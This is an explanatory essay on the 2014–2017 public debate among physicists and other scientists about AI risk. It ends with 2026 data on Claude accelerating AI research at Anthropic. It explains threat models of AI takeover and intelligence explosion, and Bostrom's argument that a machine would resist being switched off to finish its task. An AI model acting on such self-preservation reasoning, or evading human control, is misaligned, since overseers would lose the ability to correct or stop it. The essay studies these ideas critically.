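# How prominent scientists outside AI argued about the risks of intelligent machines, 2014 to 2017

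## Who spoke, and what machines could do in 2014

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do. For decades, the question of whether such machines could one day endanger humanity interested mainly science-fiction writers and a few specialists. Between 2014 and 2017 it became widely debated in public, and many of the best-known participants were scientists from other fields. The physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the astronomer Martin Rees warned that people might lose control of advanced AI. The physicist Lawrence Krauss, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, the engineer and television presenter Bill Nye and the psychologist Steven Pinker thought this fear was misplaced, or at least premature. The physicist Michio Kaku's view was somewhere between the two.

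### The speakers

The best-known article of 2014 on the risks of intelligent machines had an AI researcher among its authors. Hawking wrote *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* for the British newspaper The Independent with Tegmark, Wilczek and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook. Tegmark was outside AI only at the start of the period. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which he wrote with Russell and Daniel Dewey, appeared in a journal of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and he later turned his own research at MIT to machine learning, which builds programs that learn from examples.

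The people who warned also knew one another. Cambridge's Faculty of Philosophy (2014) listed Hawking, Tegmark and Russell as advisers to the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. io9 reported that Rees had started the centre with the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Tegmark co-founded a similar body, the Future of Life Institute, in 2014, and Scientific American described the public worries of Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk as responses to one of Tegmark's initiatives. Because of these ties, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached the same conclusion separately.

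Hawking, though, had held his view since at least 2001. Carrell (2001), in *Hawking*, told British readers that Hawking wanted genetic engineering to keep people ahead of computers. The story had been translated from English into German and back, and had lost some of its meaning. Angelica (2001), in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, obtained his original words: "There is a real danger that computers will develop intelligence, and take over." He urgently wanted a direct connection between brains and computers. He thought genetic engineering was too slow, because it takes about 18 years to see the effect of a change, while computers doubled their speed and memory every 18 months.

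Rees's 2003 book had already listed super-intelligent robots as a threat, along with engineered organisms and self-reproducing nanomachines, according to The Independent's *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*. In an interview recorded in September 2010, Kaku told Big Think that machines might be as smart as monkeys by the end of the century and could then form plans of their own. He proposed putting a chip in their brains to shut them off if they had murderous thoughts.

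Most of the doubters joined the debate in early 2015. That January, the website Edge.org used its annual question to ask scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. Krauss (2015), in *What, Me Worry?*, shared few of the then-current concerns, and Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, called them "a waste of emotional energy." Two months later, Tyson and Nye discussed the subject on Tyson's radio show, StarTalk, in *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*, an episode built around an interview with Musk.

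| Speaker | Field | Public platform | Early notable statement on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen Hawking | Cosmology, Cambridge | *A Brief History of Time* and worldwide fame | 2001: computers could develop intelligence and take over |
| Martin Rees | Astrophysics, Cambridge | Astronomer Royal, former president of the Royal Society, popular books | 2003: super-intelligent robots are among the century's threats |
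| Michio Kaku | Theoretical physics, City University of New York | Bestsellers, television | 2010: machines could turn dangerous at the level of monkeys |
| Max Tegmark | Cosmology, MIT | *Our Mathematical Universe*, Future of Life Institute | 2014: co-author of the article in The Independent |
| Frank Wilczek | Particle physics, MIT | 2004 Nobel Prize, popular books | 2014: co-author of the same article |
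| Lawrence Krauss | Theoretical physics, Arizona State University | Popular books, lectures | January 2015: thinking machines are welcome and not near |
| Steven Pinker | Psychology, Harvard | Bestsellers on language and human nature | January 2015: intelligence brings no wish to dominate |
| Neil deGrasse Tyson | Astrophysics, Hayden Planetarium, New York | StarTalk, the 2014 television series *Cosmos* | March 2015: one could unplug the machine |
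| Bill Nye | Mechanical engineering, formerly at Boeing | *Bill Nye the Science Guy* | March 2015: the machine depends on people for its power |

### What machines could do

Hawking and his co-authors pointed to self-driving cars, a computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the phone assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana. Newspaper readers would have recognized all of these, and each was good at a narrow job.

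The *Jeopardy!* winner was Watson, an IBM system that beat two champions in 2011. It searched a large store of text for candidate answers, scored each one and gave the best one if its score was high enough. In one final round, it answered "Toronto" to a clue in the category "U.S. Cities." Siri, which Apple put on its phones the same year, turned speech into text and matched the request to a limited set of tasks, such as setting an alarm. It usually answered other requests with a joke or a web search.

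Image recognition was advancing fastest. In the yearly ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories, with five guesses allowed per picture. The best error rate fell from about 26 percent in 2011 to under 7 percent in 2014. Most of the improvement came from deep learning, in which engineers trained large networks of simple numerical units on more than a million labeled pictures. Training adjusted the networks until their labels matched the ones supplied. The resulting programs could identify a dog in a photograph but had no general knowledge of dogs to reason with.

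Google's experimental cars drove themselves on public roads with a person ready to take the wheel, and Scientific American soon reported that self-driving cars had covered nearly two million miles. Russell and colleagues also listed translation, walking robots and question answering, and called all of these successes in "component tasks." That description was fair, because nobody had combined the components into a machine that could move from one kind of problem to another as a person does.

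In 2014, no public system could write a competent essay or a working program on request. Krauss remarked in Big Think's *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking Fear a Robot Apocalypse* that robots couldn't even fold laundry. He was nearly right, though a research robot at Berkeley had folded towels in 2010, taking roughly 25 minutes each. The same year, Kaku had compared the best machines to insects. A specialist interviewed in Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) said that even the intelligence of a mouse was far off.

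In 2014, Hawking, who had motor neurone disease, was trying new software that learned from his past writing to predict his next word, as The Conversation's *Is Stephen Hawking right?* explained. Next-word prediction, on a vastly larger scale, became the basic training task for the language models of the 2020s.

### The terms of the argument

Speakers on both sides often confused different kinds of machine. On StarTalk, the studio guests usefully divided AI into narrow, general and super, but they classed Watson, a narrow system, as general. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means a machine that can do most intellectual tasks a person can, rather than one narrow task. A single system that could draft a contract, learn chess and diagnose an engine fault would be on the way to qualifying.

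A *superintelligence* is a machine much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess. A superintelligence would argue better than the best lawyers, calculate better than the best physicists, and design AI better than AI researchers.

That last ability leads to the *intelligence explosion*, a feedback loop in which machines design better machines at a growing pace. The British statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965, in a passage reprinted in *Anticipating the singularity* (Wood, 2008). Good began with a machine that far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than people can, and that one could design a better one still. He concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine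 is the last invention that man need ever make."

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he left open how long each machine would take to design the next, which determines the pace. Suppose the first machine takes two years to design its successor, and every later machine takes half as long as the one before. The endless series would then fit into four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). If each improvement instead takes twice as long as the last, the machines still improve, but more and more slowly, and there is no explosion. Much of the later quarrel over timing depends on which case is closer to the truth, a question about research and engineering.

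*Alignment* means making an AI system's goals match what people intend. Musk gave Tyson an example of how this could fail. He said a superintelligence told to maximize human happiness might kill the unhappy people and pump the rest full of dopamine and serotonin. The machine would be following its instructions without malice, but the instructions would leave out most of what their author cared about.

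An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be horrific but not an existential catastrophe, because the survivors could rebuild. A machine government that nobody could ever remove might be one even if everybody lived. Reporters blurred this distinction. For example, io9 wrote that Rees gave humanity about a 50 percent chance of surviving until the next century, but his book gave those odds to "our present civilisation," which could collapse and leave many people alive. The figure also covered every danger he discussed, and AI was a small part of that.

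### What else happened in 2014

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company that had set out to build general learning systems, for several hundred million dollars. DeepMind had recently shown a program that learned to play Atari video games from only the screen image and the score. The same method worked for seven games and beat a skilled human at three, although the program had to learn each game from scratch. This was a small step towards generality, and the price suggested that Google took that aim seriously.

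That summer the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine's intelligence and its goals can vary separately, so a brilliant machine could have a trivial goal. He also argued that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to stay switched on and gather resources. In his stock example, a machine told to make paperclips turns the planet into paperclips. Bostrom was describing what could follow if someone built such a machine, and he was uncertain when anyone would. People in the debate took their vocabulary from the book, even if they disliked it. The prompt for the 2015 Edge.org essays named Bostrom, Rees and Hawking together, according to *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on AI risk.

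Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, made the headlines. In 2014 he said that AI developers were "summoning the demon" and called AI humanity's biggest existential threat, according to Fox Business' *Stick to cars and rockets, Elon*. He had invested in Vicarious, an AI start-up, to keep an eye on the field, and in January 2015 he pledged $10 million to safety research. When Popular Science asked Vicarious what it was doing to guard against superintelligence, the company's answer was, in effect, nothing. The NESS's *The Future Threat of AI*, a skeptics' blog post from December 2014, predicted that the names of Hawking and Musk would distract the media "for a day or two," but the argument lasted much longer.

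### Whose judgment counts

The roboticist Rodney Brooks did not think people should listen to cosmologists about computers. In an interview reported in El Cronista's *Elon Musk vende humo, según el mayor experto en inteligencia artificial*, he said that Hawking, Rees and Musk did not work in AI, and that those who did knew how hard it was to make anything work on a large scale. The publicity for Tyson's show leaned towards the opposite view. Simons (2015), in *Sunday*, presented Gates, Hawking and Musk as people nobody could call technologically illiterate, which is true but does not show that they knew the research.

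The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne makes the complaint more precise in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018). He defines an expert as someone who has enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to weigh that evidence. A trespasser is competent in one field but passes judgment in another where he lacks that competence. One of Ballantyne's examples is Tyson's claim that philosophy is useless. By this standard, Hawking, Krauss, Tyson and Nye were all trespassing when they talked about the future of machine learning. If Brooks's objection succeeds, it is a reason to dismiss such scientists' reassurances as well as their warnings. Pinker is a harder case, because he studies language and the mind, and in 1988 he and the linguist Alan Prince published a long critique of a neural network that learned English past tenses.

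AI researchers disagreed about the risks, so deferring to them did not settle the matter. Eric Horvitz, who directed a Microsoft research laboratory, told Fortune in *Forget the naysayers* (2015) that he did not expect people to lose control of AI. Russell took the opposite side, and years later he was still answering his colleagues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. Popular Science had quoted Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, against the alarm, but in 2023 he became one of the most prominent people raising it.

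Part of the trouble is that the question is what Ballantyne calls "hybridized", meaning that answering it takes evidence or skills from more than one discipline, and specialists in any one of them will lack some of what they need. Horvitz, for example, explained his confidence by saying, "We will be very proactive in terms of how we field AI systems." This is a prediction about how companies and governments will behave, and knowing how the algorithms work is of limited help in making it. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects that Ballantyne overlooks the good outsiders can do, and asks who gets to draw the boundaries. Ballantyne does leave outsiders free to investigate, but he distrusts their confidence.

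It seems better, then, to consider the scientists' claims one at a time. Some were about physics, such as the statement by Hawking and his co-authors that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does. Three of the four were physicists. Kaku, also a physicist, was speaking within his field when he told Big Think that shrinking silicon transistors would run into heat and leaking electrons. He then predicted that the industry would move beyond silicon in 10 to 15 years, but that was a forecast about engineering and business. Sixteen years later, AI still runs on silicon, and chipmakers have found much of the extra computing power by running many processors side by side.

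The Nobel-winning astrophysicist John Mather argued in *It's Going To Be A Wild Ride* (2015) that no known law of nature forbids general AI, "so I think it will happen, and fairly soon." The absence of such a law shows only that general AI is possible. Mather based his timing on the money going into electronics, a subject an investor might know better than an astrophysicist.

Krauss supported the opposite forecast with a calculation. He estimated that a computer equal to the human mind would need 10 terawatts of power, while the brain uses 10 watts. Closing that trillionfold gap would take about 40 doublings in efficiency, or 120 years at three years per doubling. The arithmetic is correct, but the 10-terawatt figure depends on how much computing a mind requires, which is a question for neuroscience and computer science, and the three-year figure depends on how fast engineers will go on improving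 their machines.

In *Three Observations on Artificial Intelligence*, Wilczek (2015) was most alarmed by military AI. He argued that rival armed forces have vast resources and feel compelled to compete, and that a machine they build to be alert to threats might become paranoid and aggressive. Wilczek's Nobel Prize, for work on the force that binds atomic nuclei, is no reason to believe or dismiss this argument. It concerns the incentives of states, and readers can judge it without knowing any physics.

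## The 2014 warnings from Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek

A year before his essay on military AI, Wilczek signed a broader article with Hawking, Russell and Tegmark. The Huffington Post published it in April 2014 as *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines*, and The Independent ran a slightly different version on May 1 with a headline about the film *Transcendence*. The four scientists worried that the film would tempt people to dismiss intelligent machines as science fiction, and they wrote that doing so would be "potentially our worst mistake in history."

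### The argument of the article

Hawking and his co-authors had about 600 words and did not number their steps. In order, the steps are roughly these:

1. No known physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does.
2. Machines with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve their own design, so the change could be explosive.
3. Nobody yet knows whether people could control such machines.
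4. Little serious research addresses the problem.
5. Therefore, people should start working now to improve the chances of a good outcome.

The claim about physics is the safest. Brains are made of matter, and evolution built them under constraints that engineers don't face, such as the need for a baby's head to fit through the birth canal. Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek overstated the claim when they wrote that there are "no fundamental limits to what can be achieved." Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a machine running on 10 watts, Krauss's figure for the brain, could erase at most about 3 × 10²¹ bits per second. But most estimates of what the brain computes are far below that limit, which leaves plenty of room for machines that compute more than the brain does.

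Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek took the idea of self-improvement from Good and credited him. They wrote that machines "could" improve their design and that an explosive transition "is possible," but gave no probability. They could imagine machines outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing researchers, out-manipulating political leaders and developing weapons that people couldn't understand after such a transition.

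Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek thought the nearer dangers they listed, autonomous weapons and AI's effects on jobs, depended on who controlled the technology. In the longer term, they wrote, AI's impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all." They did not argue that control would fail or that the machines would be hostile.

The best-known passage is about aliens. Suppose a superior alien civilization sent a message saying that it would arrive in a few decades. People would probably not reply, "OK, call us when you get here," and leave the lights on, but the authors thought that this was more or less how the world was treating AI. (Wei, in *We should take Skynet seriously*, quotes a version in which the aliens send a text message.)

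The alien comparison supports the claim that too little research is under way, by suggesting that a wait of several decades doesn't justify doing nothing when so much is at stake. It can't support the claims about physics, self-improvement or control, because the story starts with the equivalent facts given. The aliens exist, they are superior, and they have said when they are coming. Nobody had received such a message about AI, so a reader who doubted that anyone would ever build a superhuman machine could agree that people should prepare for the aliens and still see no reason to act on AI.

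The comparison also leaves out a fact that helps the authors' case: people design AI systems and can change the design or decide not to build them, whereas they have no say in what arriving aliens are like. Early work should therefore be more likely to help with AI than with aliens.

That argument still depends on research being useful decades ahead, which the authors did not defend. A critic could say that nobody can make a machine safe before knowing how it works. That December, David Dowe, a computer scientist at Monash University in Australia, quoted one answer in a commentary for The Conversation. It came from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, who wrote in 1967 that he saw no prospect of very intelligent machines in the near future but wanted many people to think hard about the dangers anyway. Solomonoff expected the breakthrough to be sudden. Researchers would have no practical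 experience with serious machine intelligence, and "a month or so later" they would have a very intelligent machine and all the dangers of their inexperience. If he was right, safety research that starts only after the machine exists will come too late.

To show that little research existed, the authors named four nonprofit institutes that worked on the problem. They had ties to two of these, the Future of Life Institute and the Cambridge centre, so they had a stake in the conclusion, although the field was indeed tiny.

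The argument is hard to refute because it holds even if an intelligence explosion is unlikely, as long as the chance is high enough to justify some preparation. To reject the conclusion on its own terms, a critic has to show that the chance is negligible or that early work would be wasted.

### The BBC interview

Seven months later, on December 2, 2014, Hawking made a much stronger claim, telling the BBC that developing full AI "could spell the end of the human race." The BBC had asked him about his new word-predicting system, which Intel had developed with help from the British company SwiftKey. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he said the primitive AI developed so far had been very useful, but he feared the consequences of building something that could match or surpass people.

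His first reason was that such an AI would no longer need people to improve it, because it could "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate." His second was that humans, "limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete, and would be superseded."

Hawking's December statement to the BBC went further than the spring article. He said that full AI would improve itself, whereas the article had claimed only that superhuman machines could, and he was worried about machines that merely matched people. He also no longer treated control as an open question, since people who "would be superseded" have presumably lost control already. The BBC quoted his warning but no call for research. Some of the difference probably arose because Hawking was answering a question about his own equipment and had no co-authors to add qualifications.

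Hawking's remark about evolution was new, but incomplete as he stated it. Human brains have changed little in tens of thousands of years, but people rarely compete by evolving. They learn from one another, build tools and set up institutions, all of which can change within a lifetime. The fair comparison is between machines and people who have machines to help them. Hawking had recognized this in 2001, when he called for a direct connection between brains and computers.

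Hawking's point can be repaired, though. Whatever tools people use, they still have to read, think and decide at the fixed speed of a human brain. If machines kept redesigning themselves faster and faster, human culture would eventually fall behind too. But this doesn't show that people would go extinct. Cars superseded horses, and there are still millions of horses. Hawking also needed to explain why superior machines would harm people, which he did the following year by comparing humanity to ants in the way of a building project.

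### The replies in December 2014

To balance Hawking's warning, the BBC quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of Cleverbot. Cleverbot was a chat program that learned from its past conversations and had done well in Turing tests, in which judges try to tell from typed answers whether they are talking to a person or a machine. Carpenter believed that people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time" and that it would help solve many of the world's problems.

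Carpenter's views overlapped with Hawking's. He thought the computing power and algorithms needed for full AI were a long way off, but he expected full AI within the next few decades. He also said nobody could know whether a machine that exceeded human intelligence would help people, sideline them or destroy them, which is very close to what the article had said about control. He was betting on a good result, but that was compatible with wanting someone to study the bad ones.

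Four days after the interview, Ingham and Mollard (2014) collected more reactions for the news agency AFP in *Artificial intelligence*. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI expert and philosopher in Paris, called the warning "over the top" and said there was "no data to back" Hawking's opinion that technology would develop separately from humans. This was a good reply to Hawking's prediction in the BBC interview, but a weaker one to the article, in which he and his co-authors claimed only that an explosive transition was possible and complained that hardly anyone was studying it.

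Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, did not expect full AI in his lifetime. He said robots did badly in places full of noise, movement and unfamiliar objects because they lacked the common sense people use to interpret such surroundings. Mathieu Lafourcade, a specialist in AI and language at Montpellier, pointed out that chess programs beat people without being more intelligent. Both were right about the machines of 2014, but Hawking, who had praised those machines as useful while calling them primitive, feared later ones.

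Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University, objected that evolution has given people a drive to survive, which is key to AI but very hard to build into a machine. If he was right, Hawking's image of machines competing with people may be misleading, because a machine without that drive has no reason to compete. A possible answer in Bostrom's book is that a machine can have a reason to stay switched on simply because it can't finish its task otherwise.

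Others sided with Hawking. Bostrom told AFP that the threat was not immediate but that machine intelligence would eventually overtake biological intelligence, with "significant existential risks." The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui, of Lausanne University, was glad that someone from the hard sciences had said what she had been saying for years. She expected people to gradually hand over responsibility for human life to machines.

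Dowe shared Hawking's concern and took it in a similar direction to Cerqui. He thought that systems could go out of control without consciously taking over, and that some might be so fast and have such small components that people would struggle to repair them or turn them off. In one of his examples, speech recognition software makes a mistake, a bad automatic translation makes it worse, and the result subtly corrupts a machine's instructions. This could happen without a superintelligence, so even people who thought Hawking's machine was centuries away could worry about it.

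### Hawking's later speeches

Hawking kept returning to the subject. He told the Financial Times, in *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*, that AI could become "a real danger in the not-too-distant future" if it learned to design improvements to itself. At Google's Zeitgeist conference in May 2015, he said that computers would overtake humans within the next 100 years. That range is broad enough to be consistent with almost everything the doubters had said, including Cohn's guess of many decades.

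Hawking's last major speech on AI was at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, on November 6, 2017, four months before he died. IBTimes UK quoted him as saying that computers can "in theory" emulate human intelligence and exceed it, which repeated the article's claim about physics. He hoped AI might help undo some of the damage industrialization had done to nature, but he said that creating it could also be the worst event in the history of civilization, and that "we just don't know" which to expect. He said AI might help people "infinitely," or it might push them aside or even destroy them, according to The National's *AI could be 'worst event in the history of our civilisation'*. Carpenter had said this in nearly the same words in his reply to Hawking three years earlier.

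Only a week before Lisbon, Hawking had told Wired that AI would eventually replace humans altogether, as Detrick (2017) reported in *Stephen Hawking Isn’t Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill Us All*. His view had therefore probably not softened. He seems to have held both hope and fear about AI throughout, and to have voiced one or the other depending on the occasion.

### Self-improvement in 2026

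Ganascia was right that Hawking had no data in 2014. There is now a good deal, much of it from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how Claude does a growing part of the work of developing new versions of itself.

The figures for code have risen fastest. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, and LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) took its headline from the share of code that Claude writes. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) gave further details from the amended filing of November 2. Anthropic also began to publish how much of its research AI performs in a September post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. KSL carried a Reuters story on the results, *Anthropic says Claude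 now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*.

| Measure | Earlier | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May, over 90% in September | Anthropic, Europa Press |
| Daily code per engineer, compared with 2024 | 1 | 8 times in the second quarter, over 45 times in the third | Anthropic, Europa Press |
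| Share of AI research and development that Claude led | 1% in March 2026 | 26% in August | KSL |
| Speed-up Claude achieved in code that trains a small model | About 3 times in May 2025 | About 52 times in April | Anthropic |

The amount of code is a poor measure of the speed of research. Anthropic warned in June that its figure of 8 times almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, and the same must be true of the figure of 45 times. The two figures are also not directly comparable, because the first describes a typical engineer and the second is an average, which a few very heavy users of AI can raise.

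The share of research is closer to what Hawking and his co-authors had in mind. In August, Claude led 26 percent of the work and collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of it. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work that Anthropic measured.

In one experiment in AI-led research, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between how well the weak supervisor did by itself and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed roughly 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours of work and used about $18,000 of computing. They designed every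 experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Choosing what to do next was harder for Claude. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had sent a session in the wrong direction and asked several models what they would have done instead. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion of Mythos Preview, the best model in the spring of 2026, 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's move had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

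METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic trying to find out whether these ways of working are making AI improve faster. Lorica (2026) summarizes the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when the researchers included models from other companies. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't retrace all of the reasoning.

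Doubling the pace may sound modest next to 45 times as much code. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why it isn't. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her estimate has three steps:

- A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of its algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Say that each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, or two in total. To reach four while computing power still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three.
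- Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labor, so making it three times as fast takes nine times the labor. Cotra's range is four to nine.
- Researchers find the easy ideas first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labor. She guesses that the gain is now about tenfold.

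Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about twelvefold, which is close, although Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain.

AI is already speeding up the development of AI, and this began with models well short of superintelligence. In their 2014 article, Hawking and his co-authors, following Good, expected self-improvement to begin after AI surpassed human intelligence.

This is still not an intelligence explosion, because Good's loop requires each round to be quicker than the one before. Progress that doubles its pace and then holds steady is fast, but it doesn't meet that condition. Whether the rounds keep getting quicker depends on how much each new model speeds up research and how much harder the next advance is to find. Suppose the next advance takes twice as much research as the last. If the new model makes research three times as fast, the advance will arrive in two-thirds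 of the time, and the loop will speed up. If it makes research only one and a half times as fast, the advance will take a third longer, and the loop will slow down.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR has so far seen no strong diminishing returns and no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

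People would also have to stop being the slowest part of the process. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole job would go ten times as fast, and no improvement in the AI could speed it up further. Programmers call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it, because Claude wrote so much code that human review became a bottleneck. Even an AI that could do everything, including deciding which problems to study, would need chips and electricity for its experiments. Anthropic lists the pace of chip-making and of expanding the power grid among the things that could hold progress back.

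Hawking told the BBC that AI would take off "on its own." That has not happened, and Anthropic told investors that it does not expect to be able to let Claude design and build successive generations safely without meaningful human oversight. Nor has the change come within a month, as Solomonoff feared, so people have had some time to measure it, though they may not have much to spare. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic also warned in its amended filing that its data on the pace of development arrive late, and that it might not recognize a sharp acceleration until after it had happened.

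## January 2015: physicists on how far off thinking machines were

Hawking and his co-authors had not said when superhuman machines might arrive. About six weeks after his BBC interview, several other physicists discussed the timing in their answers to Edge.org's annual question, *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). In his introduction, the literary agent John Brockman, who ran the website, asked contributors to leave out science fiction and films. He published 186 answers, which averaged about 700 words. Many contributors were his friends or clients, so their answers are a poor guide to what physicists in general believed.

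### Possible, but when?

Most of the physicists thought that machines could think because they saw people as machines that think. Sean Carroll (2015), a theoretical physicist at Caltech, argued in *We Are All Machines That Think* that physics already has a complete list of the particles and forces in everyday matter, which leaves no room for a special life force. Wilczek started from Francis Crick's hypothesis that the mind emerges from matter and concluded that natural and artificial intelligence differ only in how they are made. Tegmark (2015), in *Let's Get Prepared!*, described his brain as quarks and electrons arranged to act as a computer, and knew of no physical law against building "even more intelligent quark blobs." Krauss doubted that such machines were near but also saw no obstacle in principle.

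They disagreed much more about dates. Mather, who expected general AI "fairly soon," answered two objections. The first was that nobody understands intelligence well enough to build it. Mather replied that a set of 46 chromosomes doesn't understand intelligence either, yet it directs the growth of a brain. That is a good reply, and engineers have since trained very capable models without a theory of intelligence. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce those chromosomes, so the example doesn't show that building intelligence can be quick. The second objection was that Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, would soon end. Mather granted that this might delay things "for a while, but time is long," which supports expecting general AI eventually rather than soon.

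Tegmark gave no date but reported that most of the AI researchers at a recent conference put the odds of human-level AI in their lifetime above 50 percent. His institute had organized the conference, which was about the future of AI, and people who accept such an invitation may take the prospect more seriously than their colleagues do. But a broader poll had similar results. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, reproduces the results from a group of highly cited AI researchers, whose median dates for human-level machine intelligence were 2024 for a 10 percent chance, 2050 for 50 percent and 2070 for 90 percent. The pollsters worried that skeptics had ignored the survey, so they pressed 17 people who hadn't replied. Only two answered, and both gave dates earlier than the average.

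Carroll and Wilczek offered no forecast, although Carroll noted that AI had proved much harder than many of its pioneers expected. In *Yes, But*, Neil Gershenfeld (2015), a physicist at MIT, warned against extrapolating. He wrote that the first doublings of a new technology look trivial, later ones look like a revolution, and then growth usually runs into limits. He thought AI was already going through this.

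Freeman Dyson (2015), a 91-year-old physicist who had helped to create the modern theory of light and matter, wrote in *I Could Be Wrong* that he did not believe thinking machines existed or were likely to exist in the foreseeable future. He added that if he was wrong, "as I often am," his thoughts on the question were irrelevant, and that if he was right, the question itself was irrelevant. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2015), in *What I think about What to Think About Machines That Think*, liked the humility of Dyson's three-sentence answer but found little or no substance in it.

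The computer scientists did not agree either. In MIRI's selection of their essays, Brooks wrote that researchers had no idea how long it would take to give deep learning the abilities it lacked, or whether the approach would reach a dead end. Joscha Bach expected AI to replace inventors, strategists and eventually AI programmers, though not instantly.

### Rees's machine successors

Rees (2015), the Astronomer Royal, thought that the two camps were closer than they sounded. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, he wrote that they differed about "the rate of travel, not the direction of travel." The cautious camp expected machines to take centuries rather than decades to surpass people. That difference hardly matters on an astronomical timescale, because the Earth has billions of years ahead of it and a few centuries are less than a millionth of that.

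Rees argued that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and speed of organic brains, and that human brains may already be close to the limit. Silicon computers are free of those constraints, so he thought they might develop as far beyond people as people have beyond single-celled organisms. Machines also do not need air or a biosphere. He expected them to do their largest building projects in space and most of the thinking in the long future, with human thought as a brief "precursor." He added that if life arose on planets around stars older than the Sun, it has probably gone through the same change, so any aliens are likely to be machines.

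The comparison of materials is sound. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a transistor can switch billions of times. Heat and the speed of light limit machines too, but those limits are much further away. Rees did not establish, however, that machines which could outdo people will also succeed them. For that, people would have to build such machines and then hand over control, lose it, or merge with them. Rees mentioned losing control and merging. Tegmark shared his view of the physics but refused to treat the outcome as settled, and suggested asking any parent how they would feel about a machine replacing their child.

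### Krauss's 120 years

Krauss was the only one of these physicists to back his view of the timing with a calculation. He compared a computer that would need 10 terawatts, more than half the power all of humanity used, with a brain that runs on 10 watts. Closing that gap would take 40 doublings in operations per watt. At one doubling every three years, a rate Krauss took from the previous decade's gains, that would take until about 2135.

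Krauss thought even this was generous. Each doubling takes a fairly radical change in technology, he wrote, and engineers were extremely unlikely to manage 40 of them "without essentially changing the way computers compute."

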